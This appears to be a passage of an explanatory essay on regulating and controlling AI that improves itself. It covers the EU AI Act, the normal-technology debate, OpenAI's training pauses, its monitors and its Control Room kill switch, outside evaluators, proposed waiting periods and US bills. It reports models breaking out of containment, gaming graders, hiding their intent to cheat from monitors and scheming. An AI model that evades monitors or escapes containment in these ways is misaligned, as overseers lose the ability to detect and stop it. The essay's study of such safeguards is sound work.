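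The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. After any substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

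Article 15 addresses a problem specific to systems that keep learning. For example, a hiring program might learn from which applicants employers interview, while the employers mostly interview the people it ranked highest. The program then learns from its own earlier rankings, and any bias in them grows stronger. This can happen after the program has passed its tests. Providers must eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

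These rules have little legal force yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

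Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which has finished training, from "learning" AI, which continues to learn in operation. An authority can treat each new version of a learned system as new software and put it through the usual cycle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's early guidance likewise covers models trained before use and leaves learning in flight for later. The X-15's controller adjusted itself in flight in the 1960s, but that was an experimental aircraft with no passengers. By separating learned from learning systems, the authorities concede that they do not yet have a settled way to certify a system that keeps learning in flight.

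### The case for familiar tools

Some researchers, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), think the old safeguards other than certification will work well for AI. Safety engineers already use fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit. Computer security specialists follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also list audits, monitoring, backup components and designs that let people undo what a machine has done.

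Some of these tools would have helped in the earlier disasters. Knight's router built up unwanted positions at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a circuit breaker tied to the account's $2 million limit would have tripped almost immediately. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies have reason to use these tools. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the safety leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. They point out that where the market does not reward safety, regulators have ended races to the bottom before, in industries such as mining, meatpacking and aviation.

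In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers create it. Deployment is slow because organisations have to change their habits and rules, which gives people many chances to step in. They think the argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A model that redesigns itself still cannot give itself a bank's permission to move money. They also wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

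### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Later events have weakened the claim that risk begins with deployment. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training after its models got past security barriers meant to contain them. This exposed people outside the company who had not adopted any system.

Slow adoption is also a poor safeguard against AI that builds AI, because the same company develops and uses it. Hospitals and banks may take years to rearrange their work around a new model, but Anthropic handed most of its own coding to AI in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that safety regulation might be harder if people adopted AI too fast for regulators to intervene. They had not seen adoption that fast in consequential tasks, but it now seems to be happening in AI research.

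A circuit breaker needs a measurable trigger. Knight could have tied one to a sum of money, but a company that wants one to trip when a model starts optimising for its grader instead of the intended task has no equally clear number to use. Wiener doubted that failsafe design does much against unrecognised dangers, and his doubt applies here too.

The journalist Derek Thompson raised that objection about AI in general. He agreed that its economic effects looked normal so far, but argued that its risks are unusual because abilities emerge that even the developers did not know about. He thought this justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, replied that such restrictions are costly and hard to enforce. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, whereas the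 methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can catch up within months. They prefer making society more resilient to attacks. Their reply is reasonable for misuse of AI, which was their subject. It applies less well to a system that its own developers cannot control, because restrictions would reach those developers.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, considers recursive self-improvement the central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it, and added in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. Nobody has achieved it fully, but the measured acceleration at Anthropic makes "nowhere close" hard to defend.

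Even so, the tools have done better than the argument about deployment. When OpenAI had to make its research systems safer, it mostly used tools from Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

### Thresholds, pauses and a central off switch

Leading AI companies have policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of ability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. For self-improvement, the Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled,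 so a company could speed up a great deal before it crossed a line like that.

Cybersecurity was the first risk to trigger the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. The framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level, and OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release halted for two weeks, and that the largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones. A second pause, of training and evaluation of the most capable models, began after an incident on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according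 to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Anthropic disagreed that such a pause was necessary. In August it argued that its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

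OpenAI's new monitoring shows how much of the difficulty lies in deciding to stop. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. In August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If a critical security boundary seemed to have been crossed, staff then had 30 minutes to show the alarm was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the work. Together the two steps could take an hour, longer than Knight's disaster lasted.

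Stopping a job is now much faster than deciding to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job gets an identity number, and whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay comes from caching recent answers, which keeps the checks from overloading the system.

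Knight's technicians had no switch like Control Room, and two features of its design address problems with earlier machines. If Control Room itself breaks down, it fails safely by denying every request. OpenAI also put the check in the software that runs the models rather than in the code for individual experiments, which researchers change constantly. An agent that rewrote its own program would not remove the check by doing so.

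Still, the switch depends on a monitor detecting a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. The monitors also cost money. OpenAI estimated in August that they used about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitored, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to monitor less.

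OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that makers of aircraft and nuclear plants use to argue that a system is safe enough. A job in which an agent runs on OpenAI's research systems must now have an approved safety case, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. However, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls the full standard "an aspirational north star". It thinks matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability. An aircraft maker can work from a list of parts and the ways they fail, while an AI developer has to argue about abilities that may appear only after the training run the safety case is supposed to justify.

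### Evaluators inside the company

A company that writes its own safety case and then approves it has a conflict of interest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations work inside its labs. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

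These evaluators can see saved versions from the middle of training and records of past interventions, which a test of the finished product does not cover. They would have a chance of catching a drift in a model's goals while it was happening. But OpenAI chose them and can stop inviting them. Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report also show that even when evaluators have good access, others may not be able to check their conclusions. Amodei wants a law, modeled on banking supervision, that would require every frontier company to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's.

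### A speed limit for successors

Amodei's proposals, published on 30 November 2026, include a direct limit on AI that builds AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that 60 to 90 days would have to pass before anyone could use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares this limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

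The length of the wait matters a great deal. In the model of self-improvement with r = 2, doublings of capability eventually take only days. But if each new generation is twice as capable as the last and must wait before it helps to build its successor, no doubling can be shorter than the wait.

| Wait before a new model may help | Most doublings in a year | Largest possible growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
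| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold |

A 60- to 90-day wait would therefore turn an explosion into fast but steady growth, while a 14-day wait would barely constrain it. The longer wait would also allow about one outside assessment of each generation, since METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

A company could get round the limit by advancing in steps too small to count as "much more capable", or by improving the scaffold around an old model without building a new one. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because better methods for training honest models may improve the training of models generally.

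OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit within hours of Amodei's essay. They want shared standards to cap how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards each time its model was about to pass a set level. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond human understanding, a fear similar to Wiener's.

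They would base the levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better, and is calculated from the same probabilities as the training loss. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.04, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.04, or about 2.9. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

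Perplexity is a convenient measure because it improves smoothly as models grow. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would also not capture gains from a scaffold that modifies itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at fixing software while its underlying model, and therefore that model's perplexity, stayed the same.

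### Proposals in Congress

None of these limits is law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law, and by early December Congress still had not passed one on frontier AI. The bills and drafts differ mostly in who could stop a model and when.

| Proposal | What it would allow or forbid |
| --- | --- |
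| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | The government could halt the deployment of dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A federal judge could suspend a model, but only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's outline (November) | Regulators could block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, and new models would face the waiting period |
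| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligent AI would be illegal |

The Knight case points to a weakness in Anthropic's October draft. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that an evaluator who finds an imminent danger has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which can then ask a judge in Washington to act. An imminent danger may cause harm before the 72 hours are up. Amodei's later outline would let regulators act earlier, including before training.

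In June OpenAI had proposed a weaker role for government. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes the company's plan for a US agency that would treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority and track progress towards it, but would not "approve or block deployments". Such an agency could warn people that they were losing control, but would have no power to prevent it.

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the ban with Senator Bernie Sanders in September, responded to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that Casar also wants the next Congress to take up a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Under a ban, nobody would have to judge whether each generation is safe, but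 somebody would still have to decide when AI stops assisting researchers and starts building its successor, and companies are already moving gradually from one to the other.

Others object to handing the decision to officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never discussed aligning the regulators who would hold the kill switch. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the underlying premise that good enough operations can make the risks very small. The dispute resembles the one between high reliability theorists and Perrow, except that nuclear plant operators knew what a working plant looked like.

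### Can AI check AI?

People cannot read everything that AI systems now produce, so nearly all these safeguards rely on other AI systems. OpenAI uses models as its monitors and tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. It expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

This can work well where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce one known fault in a model at a time, such as deception or flattery. Public tests exist for many such faults, so an agent can try a fix and check whether the score improves.

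In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. They argue that even honest agents, which don't try to sabotage the work, could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, such as deciding what a laboratory honesty test implies about a far more capable system. People who train an agent on such tasks reward answers that look right to them, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people don't notice. The agent may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination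 that it is being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that ten papers could each suggest the next model is safe but share a hidden assumption. As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% prior chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. A safe model would always pass each of ten tests, and a scheming one would pass each with a probability of one third. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, in which case a scheming model passes every one. The chance that it is scheming is then about 1 in 41, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would barely change that figure.

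Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions. But copies of one model also share weights and training, and they can produce far more papers than people can check for shared faults.

Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Aviation also corrects its mistakes, but sometimes only after people have died, as when Boeing repaired MCAS after two crashes that killed 346 people. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the alignment of very powerful AI may not allow this kind of recovery, because a mistaken assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The assessment therefore has to be right before the first failure.

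They see two ways to train agents for such work. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. That requires knowing how training generalises, and experiments on emergent misalignment have repeatedly surprised researchers. The other is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until the dispute comes down to a single point that a person can settle. But some of the smaller questions may still need judgement, and existing methods do not handle uncertain answers that depend on one another.

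Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new experiments chosen to be as informative as possible. Researchers would score the condensed version by how well another agent could use it to predict the original conclusions. People could then check a handful of results closely instead of skimming thousands. But if the original research rested on a false assumption, an agent could predict its conclusions perfectly and reproduce the mistake.
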